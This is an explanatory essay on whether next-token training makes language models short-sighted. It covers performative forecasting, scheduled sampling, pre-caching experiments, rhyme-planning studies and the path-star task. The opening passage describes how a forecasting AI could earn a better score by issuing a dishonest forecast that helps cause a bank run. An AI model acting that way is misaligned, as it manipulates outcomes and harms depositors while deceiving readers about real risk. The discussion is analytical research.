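If a forecast can influence the outcome, the same score can reward the forecaster for making the outcome more certain, even if the forecast is less accurate. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula for the readers' response, only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% match the resulting chance of a run. But a forecast of about 97% gets the best expected logarithmic score, even though the chance of a run would then be about 94%. By helping to make a run nearly certain, the AI would get an average loss of 0.25 nats,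 compared with 0.67 for the accurate forecast of 60%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper score, not just the logarithmic score, there are situations where only one forecast is honest but another scores better.

Language models influence text, since people publish what the models write and developers train later models on it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* raises this as a case where consequence-blindness partly fails. But the texts are normally fixed during any one training run, so the calculation for the restatement still applies. Oesterheld and colleagues also consider repeated retraining, where each round fits the forecast to the outcomes that the last forecast produced. Under suitable conditions, this settles on an honest forecast. Which one it reaches depends on things like the starting point, and the procedure doesn't select the forecast that makes the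 world most predictable. A model retrained on its own published text could still drift far from human writing, but training wouldn't reward it for drifting toward text that is easier to predict.

### Steps that writers leave out

People do at least restate problems. Habryka's other example, the long addition, is worse for the model because the helpful step may not appear in the training text at all.

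Suppose the training text gives two long numbers followed immediately by their ten-digit sum. The writer may have used a calculator or scrap paper. The model can't do the whole addition in one forward pass and gives each correct digit a probability of 0.5, so its loss on the sum is 6.93 nats. If it wrote some other token first, it would gain another forward pass and could get all ten digits right. But moving half of its probability at the first position to that extra token would halve the probability of the correct first digit and raise the loss to 7.62 nats. The loss on the other nine digits would stay the same, because the model predicts them from the training text, which doesn't contain the extra token.

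Habryka wrote that such a token would let the model "overall achieve lower joint loss". The training text doesn't contain the token, so this would have to be a different loss, one that lets the model write extra tokens of its own and then scores only the digits. Elsewhere in the dialogue, he describes a similar setup in which a model writes out a chain of thought and is scored only on the last character. *RLP* (2025) sets up a related objective, in which the model samples a "thought" before predicting a token of the training text and is rewarded for how much the thought improves that prediction.

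People's habits suit their own circumstances. Habryka pointed out that a human writer sometimes takes a long time to choose the next word or looks something up on the internet, and that neither shows in the text. He also noted that people learn from long stretches of their own thinking to avoid whatever leads them off track, but learning to predict text doesn't teach a language model to do this, so a model that goes wrong at a certain point will go wrong there again.

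In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) give some evidence on how often useful steps appear in training text. They used a language model to label 200,000 documents from two collections of mathematical text and found that, even there, checking a result and abandoning a failed approach were both infrequent. They then built two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, one rich in such behaviour and one with very little, and continued training a small Llama model on each.

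The model trained on the first set often checked and backtracked, and the control behaved much like the original Llama. This would be expected if models acquire these habits at the rate they appear in the training text. However, Gandhi and colleagues measured the behaviour while training both models further with reinforcement learning, which can amplify a habit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the rates that next-token training produced.

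### Scoring two tokens together

Habryka suggested that a different objective would produce a "2-token reasoner". One would generate all the plausible two-token continuations and train on the joint loss from the log-probabilities of both tokens. He didn't say whether the second token should follow the first token in the text or the first token the model generated, and the whole effect depends on this.

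With the text's own first token, nothing changes. The chain rule gives

$$-\log P_\theta(y_1, y_2 \mid x) = -\log P_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1)$$

and ordinary training already adds up the two terms on the right. Scoring a hundred true tokens jointly would make no difference either.

In the dialogue, dxu asked whether a 2-token reasoner was just a 1-token reasoner with a larger vocabulary, so that a model with 10 tokens would have 100 pairs to choose from. Habryka thought not quite, because the second token would still depend on the first. But even a model that chose whole pairs at once would have the same optimum as one that chose tokens one at a time. In the restatement example, it would learn the frequencies of four pairs: 0.9% for a restatement and a right answer, 0.1% for a restatement and a wrong one, and 49.5% each for right and wrong answers with no restatement.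 It would still restate 1% of the time. Predicting several tokens at once may make some patterns easier to learn, but it doesn't change what the loss favours.

The objective does change if the model has to continue from its own first token. Suppose now that the text always gives the right answer, in three tokens, and that a weaker model gives each of them a probability of 0.9 after a restatement and 0.5 without one. Writers still restate 1% of the time. The program scores the model's first prediction against the text as before, but then draws a first token from the model, scores the three answer tokens after that, and lets the resulting loss adjust the probability of the draw. If $q$ is the probability of restating, the average loss is

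$$-0.01 \log q - 0.99 \log(1-q) - 3q \log 0.9 - 3(1-q) \log 0.5$$

This is lowest when $q$ is about 0.45, so the model would restate nearly half the time, although writers hardly ever do. If the answer were only one token long, the best $q$ would be about 0.023, because restating would seldom help enough to justify departing from the writers' habits. Habryka's expectation that joint optimisation would lead to "quite different cognition" is at least plausible for an objective like this one.

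Habryka also considered having the model write whole sentences and penalising it for each character that differs from the text. Log-probabilities would still work for scoring the true text, since the chain rule gives its probability directly, though he thought they wouldn't because one would need the probability of every possible completion. The character penalty does make the model continue from its own output, but it would also lose the variety of the original text, because a model that can't know which sentence the writer chose does best by always writing the most common character at each position.

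Other objectives that score a model's own tokens can narrow its output in a similar way. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) trains a student model to produce several tokens at once and uses an ordinary next-token model to score them. In the version used for the main experiments, the scoring model accepts only its own top choice at each position, and the student can reach the lowest loss only if its output has no randomness. In the experiments, the student's output kept some randomness but became less random, as intended.

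### Scheduled sampling

An older method puts the model's own tokens into the context and keeps the rest of ordinary training. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) worried that a model trained only to continue true text would not learn to recover from its own mistakes. At each position, their program adds the true token to the context with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise adds a token chosen by the model. Training starts with $\varepsilon$ near 1 and gradually lowers it. As *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains, the model must still predict the next token of the training text, even if the context has departed from that text.

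On image captions, the method raised the BLEU score from 28.8 to 30.6, and it contributed to the winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. Training only on the model's own tokens lowered the score to 11.2.

Scheduled sampling, as Bengio and colleagues ran it, doesn't give a token credit for helping later ones, even though the model's own tokens appear in the context. They could in principle have used the loss on later tokens to adjust the choice of the sampled token, but they left this for future work. The commenter with the Fibonacci example similarly argues that training would remove the hidden digits even if the second part of the model received them, because the part that writes them is adjusted only for errors in the first number.

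Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, also found that the optimum of scheduled sampling is not the distribution of the training text. In the restatement example, suppose a writer restated the problem and got it right, but the program replaces the restatement with the model's own token, which goes straight to the answer. The model must still predict this writer's answer. Because the program drew the replacement without regard to what the writer did, the replacement carries no information about whether the answer will be right. The best prediction after any replaced token is therefore the overall rate of right answers, 0.504.

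With a mixture of true and replaced tokens, the best prediction lies in between. In the original version of the example, where writers are right 90% of the time after a restatement and 50% otherwise, the figures are:

| True tokens in the context | Right after a restatement | Right without one | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (teacher forcing) | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| 50% | 0.702 | 0.502 | 0.504 |
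| 0% | 0.504 | 0.504 | 0.504 |

The model restates 1% of the time in every row, because this training doesn't adjust that rate for its effect on the answer. The method does change how much a restatement helps. Telling the teacher-forced model to restate every time would give 90% right answers, compared with 70% for the half-and-half model and no gain in the last row. Scheduled sampling therefore moves a model that can learn the writers' frequencies exactly in the wrong direction, towards what Huszár describes as memorising which symbols occur at which position and ignoring the content of the text so far.

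Huszár speculated that the method won a competition because training had stopped well before the optimum, and that the gain was partly a coincidence of the settings. In the captioning experiments, Bengio and colleagues also tried replacing true tokens with words picked uniformly at random. The score on CIDEr, a second measure of caption quality, was 89.5 with ordinary training, 90.9 with random words and 92.1 with the model's own words. Random words gave about half of the improvement, so part of the benefit seems to come from practice with a damaged context of any kind.

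The objection doesn't apply when the input determines the whole output, because replacing a token then can't hide any information about the one correct answer. Bengio and colleagues also tested sentence parsing, which they describe as almost deterministic, and the method raised accuracy from 86.5 to 88.1. It is still used for that kind of task. *SMORE* (2026) applies it to simulations of physical systems, where the starting state determines what follows and the main worry is small errors building up from step to step.

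### Why a real model may differ

All of this concerns the lowest point of the loss, which real training doesn't necessarily reach. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that on some tasks teacher forcing fails to produce an accurate next-token predictor. Even a good model makes small errors, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes how these add up over a long text and lead the model into contexts its training never covered.

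The errors also tend to go in one direction, because the loss favours leaving a little probability on almost everything. Huszár concludes that a model too simple to fit the text exactly will tend to cover everything in it and also produce behaviour that isn't in it. Such a model might restate problems more often than writers do, and so might solve more of them. Next-token training would then have produced a helpful habit without rewarding it for helping with later tokens.

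A model can also go beyond its training text while fitting that text perfectly, because the learner's inductive bias determines its predictions in contexts that never occur there. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* makes the related point that a short-sighted training goal doesn't guarantee a short-sighted model. Suppose writers restate their problem about once every ten pages, and no training text is longer than fifty pages. One model might learn to restate the problem every ten pages, and another to do so only up to page fifty. Both have the same training loss, but only the first will still restate the problem around page 200.

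## Do a model's internal states prepare for tokens it has not yet written?

They do to some extent. Next-token training rewards a model for computing something early that becomes useful later, though not for choosing a token that helps later ones. Experiments have found little of this preparation in small models reading ordinary text, but more in some larger models and on tasks that require it, such as arithmetic.

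### How a later loss reaches earlier computation

A commenter on the dialogue between Habryka and dxu wrote that the imagined 100-token reasoner "is how LLMs currently work". The commenter's reason was that the gradient of each prediction (the rate at which the loss changes with each weight) flows back into earlier positions. The commenter was right about the model's internal states, but not about its choice of tokens.

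A transformer keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each position in the text. The list starts as a code for the token at that position, and a stack of layers updates it. In each layer, a mechanism called attention brings in information from the hidden states at earlier positions, and a small network then processes the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at each position into probabilities for the next token.

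Suppose a training text contains "347 + 285 = 632", with one token per digit. After the model reads the 5, the next token is an equals sign, which is easy to predict. An early layer could also compute at the 5 that 7 plus 5 ends in 2. This doesn't help predict the equals sign, but when the model has to predict the last digit of the answer a few tokens later, attention can bring in the result from the hidden state at the 5. This lowers the loss on the last digit. Because that loss depends on the weights that did the addition at the 5, training strengthens them.

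The probabilities the model gives for the next token have no such effect on later losses, because under teacher forcing the next input comes from the training text. Let $h_i$ be the hidden states at position $i$ that later positions can read, $p_i$ the next-token probabilities there, and $\ell_j$ the loss at a later position $j$. Then in general

$$\frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial h_i} \neq 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_j}{\partial p_i} = 0$$

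Every position uses the same weights, so adjusting them to improve $h_i$ can shift $p_i as a side effect. But nothing steers this shift towards tokens that would help later.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

A hidden state can also be useful later without any preparation. If it encodes that the narrator of a story is a child, this helps the model predict the next word and also the next hundred. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, call this explanation "breadcrumbs", meaning that the features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones. They use "pre-caching" for computing features that are useless for the next token but useful later, such as the sum of 7 and 5 when the next token is an equals sign.

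To separate the two, they first imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights. The expected loss $\ell_j$ at position $j$ then depends on the copies up to $j$. When all the copies are equal, as they are in practice, the gradient of the total loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

Each term measures how the computation at position $i$ affects the loss at position $j$. The terms with $j > i$ encourage pre-caching, and Wu and colleagues call them off-diagonal because of their place in a grid of all the pairs. A 64-token text has 64 terms with $j = i$ and 2,016 with $j > i$. Even so, in saved checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights, the part of the gradient from each position's own prediction was consistently larger than the part from later ones.

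What Wu and colleagues call myopic training leaves out the off-diagonal terms. The model can still read earlier hidden states, but the program treats them as fixed numbers when it computes the gradient. Attention can pick up anything useful it finds there, but earlier positions get no credit for providing it. Weights $\tilde\theta$ are myopic if

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

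In words, if $\tilde\theta$ produces the hidden states at earlier positions, no other weights at the current position would predict the next token better on average than $\tilde\theta$ does. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training reaches such weights under certain conditions, including a strong form of convexity that neural network losses don't generally satisfy.

The myopia gap is the lowest loss a myopic model can reach, minus the lowest loss that any model with the same architecture can reach. If breadcrumbs are all a model needs, the gap is close to zero. Wu and colleagues estimate it by training the same network twice, once myopically and once in the ordinary way.

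### Training without credit for later tokens

They first built a task that a small network can hardly do without pre-caching. At each of 64 positions, a two-layer transformer receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

When the switch is off, the answer is the current number. When it is on, the answer is a sum of ten sines, one for each of the previous ten numbers. The sine for the current number is never part of the current answer, but if the first layer computes it anyway, the second layer only has to add ten stored values when the switch comes on. Otherwise, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once.

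At $p = 0.01$, there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will need a given sine. Ordinary training still reached a loss of 0.096 (after dividing by $p$), compared with 1.10 for myopic training and 1.26 for always answering zero. At higher values of $p$, the ordinary loss was below 0.02 and the myopic loss was between 0.97 and 1.26. Wu and colleagues could also recover the current sine from the ordinary network's first-layer output using a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the hidden states.

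Multiplication gave similar results. A small GPT-2 network multiplied four-digit by eight-digit numbers correctly 99% of the time after ordinary training and 26% of the time after myopic training. Wu and colleagues then padded numbers of up to five digits with zeros, to a length of five or ten digits. With the longer padding, the ordinary network improved, reaching 99% on pairs of five-digit numbers, while the myopic network fell from 39% to 5%. The researchers suggest that the ordinary network does intermediate steps while it processes the zeros, and that for the myopic network the extra zeros only make the relevant digits harder to locate.

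Here the training text supplies the extra tokens, so training can teach the model to use them. In Habryka's example of the long sum, the model would have had to write the extra token itself.

For ordinary language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 networks with 124 million weights from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens:

| Model | What the current position gets from earlier ones | Loss (nats per token) |
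|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hidden states trained for their own and later predictions | 3.28 |
| Myopic | Hidden states trained only for their own predictions | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Hidden states from the finished ordinary model, held fixed | 3.26 |
| Bigram | Nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12 nats, so the myopic model typically gave the right token about 11% less probability than the ordinary model did. Access to earlier tokens lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 nats, and the myopic model gets 94% of that benefit without any pre-caching. The locally myopic model can use all its computation for the next token because a separate model supplies the past, but this lowers its loss by only 0.02 nats. The ordinary model therefore loses very little accuracy on the next token by preparing for later ones. The myopic model did better than the ordinary one at the very start of a text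 and then fell behind, as one would expect if the ordinary model uses a little of its computation for preparation.

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion weights both ways, and the gap grew with size from 70 million weights upwards. But they didn't have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from finished, ordinarily trained models and continued training on 10 million passages. As a result, the myopic versions may have kept some of the pre-caching they started with, which would make the gap too small. Or myopic training may have damaged features the model relied on without leaving enough time to replace them, which would make the gap too large, perhaps especially in the larger models.

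The passages were also only about 50 words long. The experiments can show that small models get most of the benefit of context from breadcrumbs over a sentence or two, but not whether a model prepares for something several pages ahead or how much a model hundreds of times larger would pre-cache.

### Reading later tokens from hidden states

Other researchers look for preparation inside finished models. The simplest method is to check whether a probe can use the hidden states to predict tokens the model has not yet generated. *ParaScopes* (2025) counts successful decoding as planning by definition, and reports that small models carry information equivalent to at least five tokens of future text. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's computation on the prompt mostly carries information about the next few tokens, though it carries more about later ones in long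 path-finding tasks. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also reports that prediction got sharply worse for tokens further ahead when the task was to generate random samples, but later tokens became much easier to predict as the model's own output built up in the context.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that decoding later tokens from a model's internal states is not enough to show planning. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but counting in twos doesn't take a plan. They set two conditions instead. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to the later one. After "The capital of Texas",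 for example, a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would only be forward planning, because the next word, "is", would be the same whatever the capital was.

### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic found evidence of both in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which the company released in October 2024. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes how they asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They studied how it did this using a second network that approximates parts of the model with 30 million features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

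The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" features and added one for "green", one position at a time. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, because the "rabbit" features had raised the probability of "like", which sets up a comparison. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for a new word made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. In a poem about moonlight, adding "green" changed a line ending in "night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

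Claude wrote the rabbit line under greedy decoding, which picks each token without considering later ones. The middle of the line still depended on its end, because the model's internal computation took the end into account.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tools missed some features. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also a finished commercial model, so training on its own text may have contributed to the planning.

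Open models have given mixed results. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than a probe one token later. They then replaced the hidden state at the line break with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme up to 63% of the time, depending on the layer. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, but the same swap at the last word of the first line worked well. These two models apparently take the rhyme from that word and don't use the information at the line break.

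Size alone can't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma to five attention heads, the separate units that make up attention. These heads copy information about the rhyme from the end of the first line to the line break.

Hanna and Ameisen found forward planning but little backward planning when Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights wrote couplets. Changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The words in between also changed, but they didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words. These models seem to start the second line with little planning and bring in the rhyme sound near its end.

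Small models show even less sign of planning. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only just before that word. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights. Adding a rhyme word's feature at the line break made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but left the rhyme at the end unchanged. Replacing the entire hidden state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced.

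Jacopin calls this a boundary condition on the Claude result, not a refutation, because the study used far smaller models and a different method of finding features. Jacopin also warns that an effect at the last position before the output doesn't show where a model settles on a word, since random features had their strongest effect there.

### Choosing a word to fit a later one

Grammar and code provide clearer cases of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. Suppressing its features for the later noun made it choose "an" less often. In models that had chosen the wrong article, strengthening such features often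 corrected the choice.

Nainani and colleagues found that Gemma-2-2B plans on some coding tasks and not on others. In one task, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which requires an extra instruction containing the number 1. When they suppressed a feature for that "1" several tokens in advance, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma that introduces the instruction, and the program failed its test. Gemma also planned, though less effectively, without instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests. Next-token training therefore seems enough to produce some planning, which the Claude result can't show by itself.

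The studies differ in which kind of evidence they provide:

| Model and task | Information about later tokens | Causal use of it | Earlier words chosen to fit later ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, couplets | In about half of the poems | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-3-27B, couplets | Yes | Yes, at the line break | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, couplets | Yes | At the rhyme word, not the line break | Not tested |
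| Qwen-3 14B, couplets | Yes | Yes | Little evidence |
| Qwen-3 14B, "a" or "an" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemma-2-2B, carrot couplet | Only just before the rhyme | Only just before the rhyme | No |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | On some tasks | On some tasks | On some tasks |

Even myopic training would reward backward planning. Suppose "an" follows sentences like the one about financial records 20% of the time. A model that predicts from this frequency alone has a loss of 1.61 nats when the next word is "an". A model that already represents "accountant" might give "an" a probability of 0.95, for a loss of 0.05. The representation of "accountant" helps predict the next token, so in Wu and colleagues' terms it is a breadcrumb. Storing a rhyme at the line break would be pre-caching if the rhyme didn't help until the end of the line. The experiments on couplets don't settle whether Claude pre-caches, since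 its "rabbit" features may also have helped predict the first word of the line.

Hanna and Ameisen, citing Bachmann and Nagarajan, suggest that teacher forcing may reduce the pressure to plan, because a model that fails to predict "an" still gets it from the training text before it has to predict "accountant".

### Imitating a writer who plans

None of this requires the model to do anything but imitate. Suppose that people who continue the carrot line decide on its last word first, "rabbit" 70% of the time and "habit" 30%. After "His hunger was", those aiming for "rabbit" write "like" 80% of the time, and those aiming for "habit" 10% of the time. To keep the example simple, suppose also that the first three words are equally common in both groups. If $w$ is the planned word, the best prediction for the next token is

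$$P(\text{like}) = \sum_w P(w)\,P(\text{like} \mid w) = 0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.59$$

A model could memorise the figure 0.59 for a famous couplet, but for a first line it has never seen, it has to work out which words rhyme and make sense, and how a writer would lead up to each. A network of limited size most likely does this by representing the candidate words before the line is finished. Once "like" is in the text, the probability that the writer was aiming for "rabbit" rises to 0.56/0.59, or 95%, and the model's prediction for the end of the line should change to match.

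This fits the expectation of dxu that a model trained to imitate a process that looks ahead will do some looking ahead itself.

But training still doesn't push the model to write "like" more than 59% of the time, so the rhyme experiments are compatible with Habryka's corrected claim about imitation. A model would contradict that claim if it wrote certain tokens more often than they appear in its training text because they help its later predictions. None of these studies compared how often tokens appear in a model's output and in its training text.

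They do count against the idea that transformers "greedily think about the very next token", if that refers to the computation inside the network. Habryka accepted that a model might simulate the process that produced its training text, but pointed out that it would have to do so in a single forward pass. The model can continue this computation at later positions, but only by reading the hidden states from earlier ones.

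## Can next-token training miss a distribution that the model could represent?

It can, and Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple puzzle on which it does. By the chain rule, a next-token predictor can represent any distribution over texts if the network can compute the probabilities, but training may not find the right weights. The loss is lowest when the model matches the training text, but training can get stuck before that point or reach a low loss in a way that fails on new examples.

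A more common argument against language models being able to plan is that errors build up as they generate text. This argument assumes that training produced a good next-token predictor.

### Errors that build up

The AI researcher Yann LeCun is the best-known proponent of this argument, which he presented in 2023 on a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models generate each token from the ones before it.) Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, and one wrong token spoils the answer. If $\epsilon$ is the error rate and $n$ the number of tokens, the whole answer is right with probability

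$$(1 - \epsilon)^n$$

For 200 tokens this is $0.99^{200}$, or about 0.13, so 87% of the answers contain an error. For 1,000 tokens, only about one answer in 23,000 is right.

The calculation assumes that there is only one right answer, that the model never recovers from a mistake, and that the error rate stays constant. The first assumption is false for most questions, since a correct solution can usually begin in many ways. If only 10 of the 200 tokens could spoil the answer, and the model had a 1% error rate on each of those, the answer would be right about 90% of the time.

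A model can correct a mistake in the text that follows it. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a separate program could check the model's output, go back to the point of the error and try again. If the model's next token usually fits a good plan, such a program could still use the model to produce that plan. They therefore regard compounding errors as a failure to carry out a plan, which leaves open whether the model has learned one.

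Even if all three assumptions hold, the formula implies that when accuracy is already high, a small improvement can make much longer tasks feasible. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use it to calculate how long a task can be before the chance of finishing without a mistake falls to one half. Raising the accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases that length tenfold, from 69 steps to 693.

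### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to fail that often.

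To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake didn't automatically cause a new one. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose.

Models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but they still got worse when it contained some. Increasing model size therefore helps with long histories, but not with histories full of mistakes.

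Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict the likeliest continuation. If so, next-token training is working as intended. Suppose careful writers get 1% of their sums wrong and careless writers get 30% wrong. After a page with many wrong sums, the writer is probably careless, so a perfect predictor should give further errors a higher probability. The user wants correct sums, but the loss rewards accurately predicting what such a writer would put next.

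Qwen3 models with "thinking" turned on, which write out their working before each answer, did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct answers, or that the models may be less affected by earlier turns because their working from those turns is no longer in the input. Removing the earlier turns also helped models without thinking, which supports the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

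The best thinking model in these tests, OpenAI's GPT-5, could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. With a 1% error rate per step and no corrections, it would have succeeded about once in three billion attempts. Addition is easy to check and split into parts, so the result is weak evidence about longer and messier work, but it shows that a 1% error rate isn't a fixed property of models that write one token at a time.

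### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether teacher forcing can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. If it can, the model goes wrong before any errors build up.

They tested this with the path-star task, which uses a graph (a set of numbered points joined by arrows). Several separate arms lead away from a start point. The model receives a list of all the arrows in random order, the start, and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write the path from the start to the goal.

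For example, a graph might have the arms 7→3→9→4 and 7→5→1→8. The model reads the pairs 1 8, 7 3, 9 4, 5 1, 3 9 and 7 5, followed by the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The right answer is 7 5 1 8, which is easy to find by working backwards. The arrow into 8 comes from 1, and the arrow into 1 comes from 5, which is next to the start. But the model has to write 5 before 1, even though 1 is easier to find first.

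Under teacher forcing, the model doesn't need to work backwards for most of the answer. When it predicts the 1, the training program has already put the 5 into the input. Only one arrow leaves 5, so the model can find the pair that begins with 5 and copy its second number. It can predict the 8 from the 1 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

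Copying the next point is simple, so the model learns it quickly. The loss on the copied tokens then falls almost to zero, so they have little further effect on the weights. The only token left to learn from is the first step, where the model has to choose between 3 and 5.

Copying can't help with the first step, because two arrows leave the start. The model has to do several look-ups in a row, and the loss on that step falls only if it gets all of them right. With ten possible operations for each of four look-ups, only one combination in 10,000 works, and getting close doesn't lower the loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that under certain assumptions the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of look-ups.

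The later tokens could have helped, because each is the answer to a shorter version of the same backward search. The model would need only one look-up from the goal to find the 1 without being given the 5, and it could then build on that look-up to find the 5. Teacher forcing reveals the 5, which removes the need to learn the first look-up.

The argument does not apply to every learner. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that a learner favouring the same operation at every step would have only ten possibilities to try instead of 10,000. That preference is an inductive bias in the strict sense, and with the right inductive bias the training objective would no longer be an obstacle.

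### What the models learned

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style transformer from scratch, continued training GPT-2 Large, and trained Mamba, a network that carries a running summary of the text instead of using attention. Each model was trained on 200,000 examples, and the test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs but different numbers. The table gives the percentage of test paths that were entirely correct. Path length includes the start. The first four columns of results are for guessing and for ordinary teacher forcing.

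| Graph | Guessing | Small GPT | GPT-2 Large | Mamba | GPT-2 Large, teacherless | GPT-2 Large, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 points | 50 | 49.8 | 48.9 | 48.5 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 points | 50 | 49.1 | 49.2 | 48.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, 5 points | 20 | 19.1 | 19.4 | 20.2 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, 5 points | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 points | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

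With ordinary training, no model did noticeably better than picking an arm at random. To check that the models were copying, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave them the first step of a random arm. Except on graphs with 20 arms, the models then followed that arm to its end more than 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal. When given the correct first step instead, the small GPT remained accurate even on paths of 40 points, so compounding errors explain almost none of the failure.

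They also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first step. It got just 50.2% right with two arms and 18.9% with five, so the first step is hard to learn by itself. The later tokens could have made it easier to learn, but they no longer help once the model can predict them by copying.

Most of these models fitted their training examples perfectly, including the first steps, but failed to generalise. They could not work out the first steps of new examples, so they must have memorised those in the training examples. Memorising and searching backwards fit the training examples equally well, so the training loss did not favour the search.

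A program that checks the model's samples might still solve the puzzle, although Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that no program added afterwards can recover a plan that the model never learned. If a model spread its probability evenly over five arms, ten plain samples would include the right path 89% of the time, and the program could easily check which path ends at the goal. The foresight would then come from the program. This would soon become impractical on a task with many such choices, because each choice multiplies the number of combinations.

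### Reversing the answer or hiding it

In the reversed version, the model writes the path from the goal back to the start. Every step is then a single look-up, and ordinary teacher forcing works almost perfectly. Even the small GPT and Mamba scored at least 96% on every graph except the one with 20 arms, where both scored zero.

Bachmann and Nagarajan take this as evidence that the networks can learn the right-to-left solution. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a reversed model writes down each point before it finds the next, while the original task requires the model to finish the whole backward search before it writes the first step.

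Teacherless training tests that more directly. It replaces every answer token in the input with the same dummy token but still scores the model on the true path. The model can't copy from a previous point, so it has to work out the whole path from the list of arrows. GPT-2 Large had scored no better than guessing after ordinary training, but it learned to do this on several graphs, so the network could represent the solution. On one graph where the researchers tracked its progress, it learned the points nearest the goal first.

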